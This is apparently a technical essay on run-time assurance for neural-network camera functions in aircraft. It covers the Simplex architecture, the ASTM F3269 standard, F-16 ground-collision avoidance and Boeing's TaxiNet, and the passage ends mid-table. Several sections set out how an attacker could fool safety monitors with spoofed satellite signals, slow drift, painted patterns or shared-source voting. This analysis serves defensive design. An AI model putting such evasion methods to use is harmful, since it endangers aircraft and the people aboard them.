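# Run-Time Assurance for Machine-Learned Perception in Aircraft, and How It Holds Up Against Attack

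## Guarding a learned camera function with a monitor and a fallback

Run-time assurance (RTA) is a method for operating a system safely when engineers cannot fully verify one of its parts. While the system runs, a simple, verified monitor checks what the unverified part is doing or about to cause. If the check fails, a verified fallback takes over. Control engineers developed the method in the 1990s for new and complicated control software. Aviation engineers now also apply it to neural networks that process camera images.

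Such a network is a learned perception function, which turns a camera frame into a few numbers that the rest of the aircraft can use. On approach, these may be the pixel positions of the four runway corners, from which geometry gives the aircraft's position relative to the runway. On the ground, they may be the sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between the centreline and the nose. For an obstacle, they may be a box in the image and an estimated range. Guidance software then steers by these numbers much as it would by an instrument reading. Much of the camera's appeal is that it needs neither the runway transmitters of a radio landing system nor satellite positioning, which can be jammed.

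Getting a learned camera function approved is difficult. Aviation authorities accept flight software largely on evidence of how its developers built it. Under the DO-178 guidance, developers write down what the software must do, refine this into requirements detailed enough to code from, and trace each piece of code to a requirement and each requirement to a test. They must justify or remove any code that traces to no requirement. The work grows with the harm a failure could do, up to Level A for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Such a failure must be "extremely improbable", which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives as a probability of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion flight hours.

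Developers can trace a neural network's code, a modest program of multiplications and additions, but that code would run just as well if the network were useless. The network's ability to find a runway comes from its weights, often millions of numbers that a training procedure adjusted on example images, and no weight can be traced to a requirement. Nor can anyone write the requirement in terms of the input, since that would mean stating which arrays of pixel values are runways, in rain, at dusk, with rubber marks across the paint. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, make the same point about learned components in general: safety requirements concern objects and the relations between them, while a network works on pixels and internal features. They too put a monitor and a verified fallback around the learned component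 at run time.

### The Simplex architecture

Some safety-critical systems include a component that nobody can verify. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, describes a hospital pump that lets patients dose themselves with morphine. The patient is a component that cannot be verified, but the pump as a whole has to be safe. In Sha's aviation example, which is closer to the present case, a flight guidance system too complex for anything above Level C sends steering commands to a Level A autopilot, and the flight control system as a whole still has to meet Level A.

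The Simplex architecture is the general pattern for such cases. It has a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify, a simple verified controller, and verified switching logic that selects which one controls the plant (the physical system).

The monitor-and-fallback design began as a way to upgrade factory control software safely. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a line manager who refused a proven process improvement because the last change to the control code had stopped the whole line. The usual protection, identical copies that vote, did not help with upgrades. If engineers upgraded a minority of the copies, the old majority outvoted them and the upgrade had no effect. If they upgraded the majority and the new code had a bug, the system failed. The solution was to let the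 copies differ as long as each met the same safety requirements, as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep passengers alive. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the idea to a vapour-deposition process in semiconductor manufacturing, where engineers could replace a controller while the process ran. Sha's 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", turned the idea into a principle, which Crenshaw (2008) describes as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

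Sha explains the monitor and fallback with a sorting example. Suppose we have a slow sorting program that we have verified and a fast one that we cannot verify. A small verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items but never add, delete or alter one, then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does.

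Control is harder, because there is often no way to check whether a steering command is the right one. Simplex uses a weaker test. It accepts any command that leaves the plant in a state from which the simple controller can still stabilise it, and rejects any command that might not. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the 747, which had by then been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft inside the envelope that the secondary one can handle.

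So the switch to the fallback has to come early enough, and most of the engineering goes into ensuring that it does. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, point out that checking whether the next state is safe comes too late, because physical systems have inertia. Hobbs and colleagues separate the states that break no rule now from the smaller set that the fallback can keep that way indefinitely. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour is only in the larger set, because it hasn't hit the wall yet but no fallback can stop it in time.

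For braking in a straight line the smaller set has a simple formula. With distance *d* to the obstacle, speed *v* and greatest deceleration *a*, the fallback can stop in time only if

*v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

An aircraft taxiing at 10 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² needs 25 m to stop. The switching logic must therefore act at least 25 m before any boundary the aircraft must never cross, and designers add a buffer for delays and model errors. The limit at which it acts is called the trigger threshold. This assumes that the fallback still suits the aircraft. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change the dynamics so much that the original Simplex design no longer works.

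### A hijacked controller

This argument does not depend on why the complex controller misbehaves. Logic that checks only where the plant is heading treats a bug and an attack the same way, so Simplex can also be used for security. Sha and colleagues already claimed in 1995 that, with three computers monitoring one another, no error on one of them could degrade control of their demonstration pendulum, even if the error was sabotage by someone with full administrator rights on that machine.

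In *S3A*, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) adapted Simplex to protect against malware. They wrote after Stuxnet, a worm that drove industrial motors at 1,410 Hz, then 2 Hz, then 1,604 Hz, outside their normal range of 807 to 1,210 Hz, while showing the operators that everything was normal. In S3A the complex controller runs on an ordinary computer. The switching logic and the safety controller run on a separate trusted chip, which reads the sensors itself and passes copies of the readings to the computer. The chip also times the control program. A normal run takes about 5 microseconds. Injected code changes that time, and the chip could detect it within 5.7 microseconds. Plain Simplex, which monitored only the state of the pendulum used in the test, took five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds, to react to a command meant to topple it. (A table in the paper gives 10 milliseconds, which does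 not fit five cycles at 50 Hz.) The switching logic protects only against dangers that someone specified beforehand. Mohan and colleagues concede that Stuxnet's alternating frequencies would have reached the motors if nobody had programmed the logic to check for them.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, applied the idea to a quadcopter. They assumed that an attacker had taken over the complex controller and was trying to use up the trusted side's computing resources. When they flooded the trusted side with network packets, the drone flew in widening circles until its attitude error passed a limit. The monitor then switched to the safety controller, and the drone steadied. When they killed the complex controller in flight, the monitor detected the missing output and again switched to the safety controller.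 Here too the sensor readings came from the trusted side, and the position came from a laboratory motion-capture system. The threat model covered only denial-of-service attacks.

### When the unverified part supplies the state

All these designs assume that an attacker can take over the controller but not the sensors. The 1995 report explicitly assumes that the states of the plant are observable, and later theory does the same. Hobbs and colleagues define an RTA mechanism as a function of the state and the desired command, and given that state, its guarantee holds for any controller. Similarly, the plant model in the proof by Mehmood and colleagues has a term for disturbances from the environment but none for an error in the measured state.

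A learned perception function produces part of the state that the monitor relies on. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, compare Simplex to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The instructor can let a reckless student drive because the instructor can see the road. A monitor that has only the learned function's output is like an instructor who has only the student's description of the road, and it may switch to the fallback unnecessarily or fail to switch when it should.

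In the taxiing example, suppose the sensed distance to the obstacle is 16 m too long. The logic brakes when the sensed distance is 25 m, but the true distance is then 9 m, and the aircraft hits the obstacle at 8 m/s. The logic computes correctly, so verifying it more thoroughly would not prevent the collision. In general, if the logic acts exactly at its limit and the distance is overstated by *e*, the speed at impact is √(2*ae*), regardless of the aircraft's speed when braking began.

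A perception output can't be checked on its own, as a sorted list can. Checking an estimated runway position requires knowing where the runway is, which is what the network is supposed to determine. A monitor therefore needs other evidence. It can compare the output with a separate sensor, test whether the output is consistent with itself or with known geometry, or look for signs that the image is unlike the network's training images. Each of these checks is weaker than knowing the true position. But even a coarse separate sensor can be useful, because ruling out a dangerous error takes less precision than steering.

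In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) ran neural networks for a pendulum and a small rover in an isolated part of the computer, and kept sensing, monitoring and the safe controller in a protected part. They list adversarial attacks among the dangers, including printed patches and 3D-printed objects that make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence. But their monitor checks the physical state, such as the rover's speed and its distance from obstacles, and they leave monitoring the network's own behaviour to future work. The design therefore limits how much an attack on the network can affect the rover only as long as the measurements on the protected side are accurate.

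Designers of RTA systems have long known that bad data can make the fallback hazardous. The F-16's automatic ground-collision system recovers by rolling the wings level and pulling up. Hobbs and colleagues note that if the inertial navigation failed, the same system could roll the aircraft inverted and pull it into the ground. Separate integrity checks guard against this, for instance by looking for a missing signal or a value outside its reasonable range. These checks can catch a broken sensor, but they don't catch a false value that an attacker has chosen from within the reasonable range.

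ASTM International's standard F3269 has since given the parts general names that fit perception better than "controller" does. The *complex function* is the unverified part, the *safety monitor* determines whether it may stay in use, and a *recovery function* takes over if it may not.

### Errors by chance and errors by design

An adversarial error is a perception error that someone has caused on purpose. In a single frame, it may be indistinguishable from an accidental one. But adversarial errors combine differently from accidental ones, and the case for redundancy depends on how errors combine.

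Requiring five consecutive frames to agree gives strong protection only if the network's errors are independent. If the network misplaces the centreline in one frame out of a hundred, independence puts the probability of five bad frames in a row at 10⁻¹⁰. That assumption is optimistic even without an attacker, because low sun or a wet surface lasts for many frames. It fails under attack, because a pattern painted on the taxiway stays in view as long as the aircraft rolls towards it, and if it works in one frame it will probably work in the next. An error held to one side also moves the aircraft, whereas random errors to the left and right tend to average out in the steering.

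Three monitors that each miss one dangerous error in a thousand would together miss one in a billion if they failed independently. But if all three rely on one camera or one satellite signal, an attacker who corrupts that source defeats all three. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) argues that fault-tolerant architectures, including Simplex, are built for known failures that occur at random, while an intelligent adversary can exploit a weakness that all the redundant parts share. However, its own framework assumes that sensors are not spoofed or jammed.

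An attacker can also choose when to cause an error, such as in the last seconds before touchdown, when the recovery function has the least room to act. A random error is just as likely on a long straight taxiway. The attacker can also look for the most damaging error that the monitor would accept, so the monitor's average performance is a poor guide to the result. In practice, the attacker's pattern has to work from changing distances and in changing light, and the attacker may know neither the network nor the threshold. These difficulties give reason to expect fewer successful attacks, but they don't justify multiplying small failure probabilities together.

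### Two aims, one threshold

An attacker may try to cause either a *missed error* or a *forced intervention* in a monitored function. In a missed error, the perception output is wrong, but the safety monitor accepts it and the aircraft acts on it. In a forced intervention, the aircraft is safe under the complex function, but the attacker gets the monitor to take control away from that function. These correspond to missed detections and false alarms in ordinary statistics, except that here an attacker is trying to cause them.

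Consider a monitor that compares the network's sideways distance from the centreline with an independent estimate, and intervenes when the two differ by more than a threshold *T*. Let the difference vary normally around zero with a standard deviation of 1 m when nobody interferes. Suppose that a false shift of 5 m in the network's output would put a wheel off the taxiway, while a shift of 2 m would be harmless. For a single comparison the chances are these:

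| Threshold *T* | Intervention with no attack | 5 m shift accepted (missed error) | 2 m shift triggers the monitor (forced intervention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 0.006% | 16% | 2.3% |
| 3 m | 0.27% | 2.3% | 16% |
| 2 m | 4.6% | 0.13% | 50% |

Tightening the threshold from 4 m to 2 m makes the dangerous deception more than a hundred times less likely to pass, but it also gives a harmless shift in the network's estimate an even chance of stopping the aircraft. An attacker can do the same without touching the network by shifting the independent estimate by 2 m, which can make the monitor disable the network even though its output was correct.

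A shift is also more likely to trigger the monitor if it persists. At *T* = 3 m, a 2 m shift held over ten comparisons triggers it about four times in five, if the noise in each comparison is independent. Designers can make forced interventions harder by requiring several violations in a row before the monitor acts, but a false output then steers the aircraft for those extra frames. Choosing the number of violations therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing *T*.

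Less noisy evidence reduces both missed errors and forced interventions. If the noise is halved to 0.5 m and *T* stays at 3 m, the 5 m shift passes about three times in 100,000 and the 2 m shift triggers the monitor 2.3% of the time. This gain lasts only if the attacker cannot tamper with the better source. Some attacks also work at any sensible threshold. If a painted pattern shifts the network's centreline 20 m to one side, the monitor will reject the output. This is not a forced intervention in the sense above, because following the network would have been dangerous, but the aircraft still loses the function.

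The right threshold depends on how much harm an intervention does. Mehmood and colleagues observe that safety alone is trivial to achieve, because switching logic that rejects every new command is perfectly safe. Hobbs and colleagues note that lift doors may reopen for no reason, because people can take the stairs. They contrast this with the F-16 system, which one pilot reckoned pilots would switch off after a single false pull-up. That system lets the pilot choose between a normal and a minimal buffer above the terrain. The minimal buffer avoids nuisance recoveries in low flying but gives less protection.

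The consequences of an intervention in a camera function depend on the phase of flight. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but the usual recovery on final approach is a *go-around*, in which the aircraft breaks off the landing and climbs away to try again or divert to another airport. A go-around is routine and far safer than landing beside the runway, but it burns fuel, and a pattern that provoked one will still be there on the next approach. In other cases the intervention is a *disconnect*, in which a monitor or the pilot removes an automatic function from control. This may leave the crew flying by hand at low height with little warning. Engineers express the demand on the function as *continuity*, the probability that a function available at the start of an operation stays available to its end.

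The delay before the learned function regains control also matters. In the model racing car of Musau and colleagues, the learned controller regains control only after 25 control periods of safe behaviour, or 1.25 seconds. This prevents rapid switching between controllers, which can itself make a vehicle unstable. However, an attacker able to trip the monitor once a second could keep the learned controller from regaining control indefinitely.

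## The ASTM F3269 standard and its ground-collision example

F3269 is a standard for building run-time assurance into aircraft. It is published by ASTM International, which writes technical standards through committees drawn from industry, research and public authorities. A Boeing engineer chaired the working group for the current edition, and staff of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took part. A manufacturer can cite such a standard when showing an authority that an aircraft is safe, though the authority still has to agree. The main body of F3269 gives no figures for permitted delays, thresholds or error rates. Designers use it to derive requirements for their own aircraft, supply the numbers themselves, and verify the aircraft against those requirements.

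### Two editions

The first edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), had nine pages and covered only unmanned aircraft in flight. The taxiing system in the next section follows that edition. The second, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), has 21 pages, including five appendices. It was still written mainly for unmanned aircraft, but it allows for use on parts of crewed aircraft and on ground systems, and for a human to act as the complex function or recovery function. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active, with no successor, and the 2017 edition as historical.

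In the 2017 version of the standard, the safety monitor only tracked the aircraft's state in relation to possible hazards. Since 2021 it may also check the complex function's output directly. Checking the output suits a camera function better, because an aircraft can follow a wrong runway position for several seconds before its movement looks dangerous. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues described the revision in their paper *ASTM F3269* while ASTM was still balloting it. They warn that people easily mistake run-time assurance for a way of certifying flight controllers, when it could equally guard a sensor-fusion algorithm or an actuator. The 2021 text therefore refers to a "Larger System", which designers may define as the whole aircraft or one part of it.

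Both editions use "shall" for a duty and "should" for a recommended practice. A manufacturer can comply with F3269 without following a single "should".

### From sensor to switch

ASTM classifies functions and data as assured or unassured. They are assured if there is enough evidence that they meet an acceptable level of rigour. A complex function, such as a neural network or a car part with no aviation documentation, is unassured by definition, and so is the data it produces. The components that guard it may not use unassured data directly.

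Data therefore goes first to the *input manager*, an assured function that prepares it for the other parts. It conditions unassured data, for example by discarding a value that is not a number or marking a reading as out of range. It also checks *dynamic consistency* by using a known model of behaviour to compare independently measured variables. If the reported position moves 80 m in a second while the aircraft is flying at 60 m/s in still air, one of the measurements is wrong. ASTM's own example is much weaker. A magnetometer sends its heading as a 32-bit integer, and the check rejects any value outside 0 to 360 degrees. This would catch a corrupted message but not a plausible wrong heading.

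The input manager may also take a vote among redundant sensors, or combine data from several poor sensors into one better estimate. It must attach quality figures, such as accuracy, update rate and latency (delay), to everything it passes on.

The safety monitor uses only this prepared data. It may check the complex function's output, the aircraft's behaviour, or both. In the draft that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the complex function's output went directly to the monitor, and the working group was still debating whether to send it through the input manager first. The published edition sends it through the input manager. For a camera function, the input manager checks the runway estimate's range and consistency before passing it to the monitor, and otherwise preserves the estimate's behaviour.

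The monitor sends its choice to a *switch*, which accepts commands only from the monitor and connects exactly one source to the aircraft at a time. If there are several recovery functions, the monitor needs a priority scheme, such as choosing the one with the lowest risk. Mike Vukas of the FAA contributed an example in which a learning autopilot has two layers of recovery. The first is an automatic recovery function, and the second is the pilot, who can disconnect the autopilot or take the controls directly.

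A recovery function must have its output ready when it is selected, and it may accept only assured data from the input manager. The second rule excludes a recovery that steers by the network's unchecked runway estimate, but it would allow a straight climb using assured attitude and airspeed. Because the input manager's checks turn unassured data into assured data, the rule protects the recovery function only as well as those checks work.

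### Coverage

Run-time assurance works at a given point of an operation only if some monitor can detect misbehaviour there and some recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. Let *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on be the sets of operating points at which designers have shown that each monitor works, and let *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on be the same for the recovery functions. ASTM defines the coverage *C* of the whole system as

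*C* = (*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …).

A point is covered if it lies in at least one *R* and at least one *M*. Designers must work out *C* and may use the system only inside it.

Suppose a manufacturer wants a camera function to guide an aircraft from 1,000 feet down to the runway. One monitor compares the camera's estimate with satellite positions and works from 1,000 to 200 feet. Another uses a radio beam and works from 300 to 50 feet. The only recovery function is a go-around, which the designers can show is safe down to 100 feet. Together the monitors cover 1,000 to 50 feet, and the recovery function covers everything above 100 feet, so *C* runs from 1,000 to 100 feet. The manufacturer has to develop another recovery function for the last 100 feet or stop using the camera function there.

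The formula does not ensure that the monitor and the recovery function at a point can work together. A point counts as covered even if its only monitor detects an error too late for its only recovery function to work. Nagarajan and colleagues add this condition in prose, requiring a monitor that can both detect the misbehaviour and trigger a suitable recovery.

Designers also choose what an "operating point" includes. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest speed, control authority, field of view and sensor range. Their examples don't include interference, which can also change the coverage. If someone jams the satellite signal in the landing example, the first monitor drops out and *C* shrinks to between 300 and 100 feet. An aircraft at 600 feet is then outside *C* and has to stop using the camera function, even though the function still works and no part of the system has been deceived. Spoofing,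 in which an attacker transmits false satellite signals, is worse in one respect, because the monitor still appears to be available. The calculated coverage therefore stays the same even though the monitor can no longer detect the errors it was meant to catch.

### Thresholds, scenarios and delays

The *predefined bounds* are the limits the system must stay within to remain safe, and crossing one counts as a failure of the RTA system. The trigger threshold lies inside these bounds. ASTM calls the area within the threshold the nominal region and the area between the threshold and the bounds the recovery region.

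The standard describes four scenarios, all of which start in the nominal region with the complex function in control. In scenario (a), the system never crosses the threshold. In (b), it crosses, a recovery function takes over, and the complex function regains control once its output is acceptable again. In (c), the recovery function keeps the system inside the bounds, but the complex function does not regain control. In (d), the recovery function fails to keep the system inside the bounds.

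A forced intervention would look like (b) or (c). A missed error fits none of the four scenarios, because in each one a recovery function takes over whenever the system crosses the threshold. If the monitor's data is false, an aircraft can leave the bounds while the monitor's record still shows scenario (a).

Designers must also quantify every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. The 2017 edition defined response time as the sum of the input delay, the decision delay and the delay before the recovery function acted, and recovery time as the response time plus the manoeuvre itself. The taxiing aircraft from the previous section needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s. If the three delays are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 seconds, it rolls another 7 m before it brakes, so the threshold must be at least 32 m from the boundary. If the designer reduces false alarms by making the monitor wait for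 five bad frames in a row, at ten frames a second, the four extra frames take 0.4 seconds and move the threshold out to 36 m. The monitor will then stop the aircraft in some positions where it previously would not have, which offsets part of the reduction in false alarms.

### The assurance level of the guarding parts

ASTM requires the input manager, monitor, switch and recovery functions to meet the assurance levels that a safety assessment sets for them, starting from the harm that a failure of the complex function could do. Nagarajan and colleagues state the rule more bluntly, saying that these parts must meet the same level as the function they guard. If failure of a learned landing function could destroy the aircraft, that function requires Level A, and so does everything that guards it.

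The network itself does not have to meet the same requirement. Its developers can retrain it after certification with little change to the approval, which ASTM counts among the main benefits of the method. However, ASTM recommends against using run-time assurance to make up for a poor complex function.

This demands a lot of the input manager. If it fuses several sensors to produce assured data, the fusion algorithm must meet the same assurance level as the rest. Even Level A does not help if an attacker has supplied a false position in the correct format.

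### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The first appendix of the 2021 edition uses a ground collision avoidance system as a worked example. The best-known such system, Auto GCAS, has flown on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. It prevents *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground.

In this example, the complex function is the pilot. As ASTM notes, a pilot's licence is a form of evidence, but it does not cover every way a human can fail. A pilot may become disoriented or pass out. The system leaves the pilot in control until a collision is imminent, then hands control to an autopilot and returns it once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. On an unmanned aircraft, the same design could override an automatic guidance system.

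The monitor continually predicts one or more escape paths from the aircraft's present motion and its known response time, and compares them with a digital terrain map. When the comparison shows that impact is imminent, the trigger threshold has been reached and the monitor selects an escape manoeuvre. It keeps checking the alternatives while the autopilot flies the manoeuvre. On the F-16 this is a roll to wings level, then a 5 g pull-up, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The pilot can override it.

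A simplified calculation shows how much height this takes. If an aircraft dives at speed *v* and angle *γ* below the horizon, and pulls up at a load of *n* times gravity *g*, it loses roughly

*v*²(1 − cos *γ*) / ((*n* − 1)*g*)

before it flies level. At 200 m/s in a 30-degree dive, a 5 g pull-up takes about 137 m. Rolling the wings level for one second beforehand takes another 100 m, so the system has to act about 240 m above the terrain, plus a buffer.

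Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, told the student three times to recover. Around the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled up, recovering it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At more than 900 feet a second, another second's delay would have used up more than 30 percent of that height. Lockheed Martin, describing what appears to be the same flight, adds that the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder.

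The trigger has to be late as well as safe. In the appendix, ASTM warns that a pilot will regard a system with too cautious a threshold as a nuisance that interferes with the mission. Auto GCAS therefore waits until the last instant, by which time an attentive pilot would normally have pulled up.

Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, reports 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures. That is strong evidence that the manoeuvre works, although a system that failed once in about 560 attempts would still have a 5% chance of passing such a test. After a save in July 2020, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) put the total saved in service at ten aircraft and eleven pilots. Lockheed Martin's later count is twelve aircraft and thirteen pilots. Flight into terrain accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*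 estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these. These accounts give no comparable figure for unnecessary pull-ups, so they are better evidence that the system saves pilots than that it rarely raises false alarms.

The F-35 received the system in 2019. The US Navy will begin fitting it to two of its carrier jets, Aviation Week reports, and Israel will soon fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

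### The inputs it has to trust

A ground collision system needs the aircraft's position, altitude, bank angle, direction and speeds, the wind if the aircraft is slow, and a sufficiently accurate terrain map. ASTM describes good management of these inputs as vital. The input manager tracks their validity, reports it to the monitor and the recovery function, and estimates values that the sensors do not supply. According to AFRL, Auto GCAS relies on satellite positioning (GPS) and a digital terrain database.

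With the numbers above, if the altitude reading were 300 m too high, the aircraft would hit the ground before the system acted, because the system would wait until the reading was 240 m above the ground. If the reading is 300 m too low, an aircraft flying level 200 m above a plain appears to be 100 m below the surface, and the system pulls up unnecessarily. Sideways errors matter too, because the system looks up the terrain at the reported position. If that position is a kilometre off in mountains, the system may compare the escape path with a valley when there is a ridge ahead, or the other way round. Tampering with the terrain database could have the same effects without any false signal.

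The pilot's override helps against a forced intervention if the pilot is conscious and recognises the pull-up as false, but it doesn't help against a missed error. If false pull-ups lead pilots to switch the system off, it can't protect a pilot who later passes out. In the 2017 edition, ASTM recognised this effect for ordinary false alarms, which it said "undermine user confidence in the system".

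Run-time assurance is easier in this example than it would be for a camera function, because none of the monitor's data came from the unconscious student. The navigation system and terrain map still gave the aircraft's true situation, so the monitor could work regardless of why the aircraft was diving. A camera function, however, is itself a source of position data. To keep the monitor as independent of the camera as the F-16's monitor was of the pilot, designers have to give it another source of the same data. If that source is good enough to steer by, they may no longer need the camera.

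### Deliberate attack

F3269 lists "security" among its keywords, but no requirement in its main body mentions deliberate attack, which aviation authorities cover in separate rules. Like Simplex, the architecture still protects against a hijacked complex function as long as the monitor's data is sound. Its weak points are the best practices on false alarms and switching, and how data becomes assured.

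ASTM recommends that designers set the threshold to give an "acceptable false alarm rate" and write the rate into the specification. This rate describes ordinary operation. If a landing monitor raises one false alarm in 10,000 approaches, an airport with 100 such approaches a day would see one about every hundred days. But if somebody near the runway finds a way to trip the monitor, every approach there may end in a go-around, and the rate measured in testing would not predict this. A requirement that covered attacks would have to state how large a false signal the system must tolerate without intervening, and from which source.

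The harm from a false alarm depends on the recovery it triggers. One of the standard's examples, described by Nagarajan and colleagues, is a German Aerospace Center unmanned cargo aircraft with a *geofence*, a boundary around the area where it may fly. If the aircraft crosses the boundary, the system ends the flight so that the aircraft cannot reach a populated area. A false position outside the boundary could therefore bring down an aircraft that had never left its area. Designers might accept many more false alarms from a monitor that only makes a taxiing aircraft stop.

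Protection against rapid switching is also only a recommendation. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish *unlatched* systems, which give control back as soon as the aircraft is safe again, from *latched* ones, which wait for a specified release condition. In an unlatched system, an attacker who causes brief alarms can make control pass back and forth. A designer who follows the recommendation by latching prevents this, but a single brief alarm can then remove the complex function for much longer. The 2017 edition also advised that repeated recoveries in one mission may mean the complex function is performing badly. Under attack, that advice could lead an operator to withdraw a function that works.

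Two requirements in the 2017 edition came closer to the problem than any in the current 2021 edition. Manufacturers had to consider the risk that the monitor, switch or recovery function would act incorrectly, and to reduce any failure that led to such an action to an acceptable level. When deciding how to separate hardware and software, they also had to consider common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several parts at once. In the 2021 edition, ASTM requires designers to detect and handle failures of the guarding parts, but only recommends separation. A monitor that receives a false position and responds correctly to it has not failed, so the requirement to handle failures does not obviously apply. The change may matter little in practice, because the 2021 edition refers designers to general safety-assessment guidelines that include an analysis of common causes, but that analysis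 mainly covers accidents and faults.

The more basic difficulty is that "assured" describes only how a device was built or what checks a value has passed. A certified satellite receiver is assured equipment, yet it will compute a false position from false signals. If the designer classes its output as assured external data, it skips conditioning and has to pass only the consistency check.

Consistency checks need at least one source that the attacker does not control. With two independent sources, the input manager can detect a disagreement but cannot identify the false source. The safe response is to intervene, which may be what the attacker wanted. With three sources, two correct ones can outvote a false one, but this fails if all three are satellite receivers picking up the same false signal.

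Fusing sensors can also hide an attack that a direct comparison would reveal only weakly. For example, a satellite position might have a standard deviation of 3 m and an independent radio position one of 30 m. The usual method weights each source by its accuracy, so the satellite position gets 99% of the weight. If an attacker shifts the satellite position by 60 m, a check that allows three standard deviations accepts the difference, because the two sources normally differ with a standard deviation of about 30 m. The fused position is then wrong by about 59 m, but its reported accuracy is still about 3 m.

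Time histories help detect a sudden jump in position, but they are less useful against a slow drift. An aircraft's inertial system, which works out position from measured accelerations, can drift by about a nautical mile an hour, or half a metre a second, so a check that compares satellite position against it has to tolerate that much. An attacker who shifts the satellite position at that rate can build up an error of 60 m in two minutes, enough to put an aircraft well off the side of a 45 m runway.

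When several monitors give conflicting recommendations, F3269 calls for an *arbitrator* to choose among them, and leaves the arbitrator's logic to the designer. Suppose the arbitrator intervenes when at least *k* of *n* monitors object. An attacker then has to control *k* monitors to force an intervention and *n* − *k* + 1 to prevent one. These numbers add to *n* + 1, so a rule that makes one attack harder makes the other easier. With three monitors, if a single objection triggers an intervention, one corrupted monitor can stop the aircraft, but all three would have to be corrupted to let a dangerous error through. If all three must object, the attacker needs three monitors to force an intervention and only one to prevent it. A majority rule requires two in both cases. ASTM permits but does not require monitors to use different methods and different inputs. If two of the three monitors depend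 on the same satellite signal, an attacker who falsifies that signal controls the majority.

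## Neural-network taxiing with three independent position monitors

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera and a neural network to steer a taxiing aircraft along the runway centreline. Boeing developed it for Assured Autonomy, a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme on the safety of vehicles with learned components. In the programme's first phase, Collins Aerospace, Stanford University, Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota built a run-time assurance architecture around Boeing's taxiing platform, following the 2017 edition of F3269. Other groups have trained their own networks for the same task and often call them TaxiNet too, so results under that name come from several networks.

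### The network and its failures

The camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. The network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline (the *cross-track error*) and its angle to the line (the *heading error*). A conventional controller turns these two numbers into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement is that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

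Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet in the X-Plane flight simulator without first knowing which images Boeing had used to train it. They simulated more than 4,000 runs of 30 seconds, varying the time of day, the weather and the starting position. A run passed if the aircraft came within 1.5 m of the runway centerline in the first ten seconds and stayed there. Only 55.2% of runs passed, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. When the researchers repeated failed runs using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates, every run passed, so the failures came from perception errors.

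The network did badly in the dim early morning and at a crossing runway, where the markings disappeared. It also did badly on clear afternoons because the aircraft's own shadow enters the image shortly after noon. Switching off shadows in the simulator eliminated the afternoon fluctuations.

Retraining on a new, more varied set of images raised the pass rate to 82%, and the best version reached 86%, with 0.5% of runs leaving the runway. But training the 82% network further with extra images of the crossing lowered its pass rate to 73%. The researchers call a 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system, but note that TaxiNet is a prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

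### Three estimates of one position

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) lists four things a monitor can check: a network's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs, and the state of the aircraft it steers. The taxiing demonstration relies mainly on checking the aircraft's state. Three monitors estimate the cross-track error without using the network, and the system intervenes if the aircraft is too far from the centreline or is on course to be.

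| Monitor | How it estimates the cross-track error | When the system uses it | How it gets a starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the velocity measured from satellite signals | First choice | The vision monitor's estimate resets it |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line by conventional edge and pattern detection | GPS is unavailable or has the larger estimated error | Each image gives a new estimate |
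| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | GPS and vision are both unavailable | The best estimate from GPS or vision |

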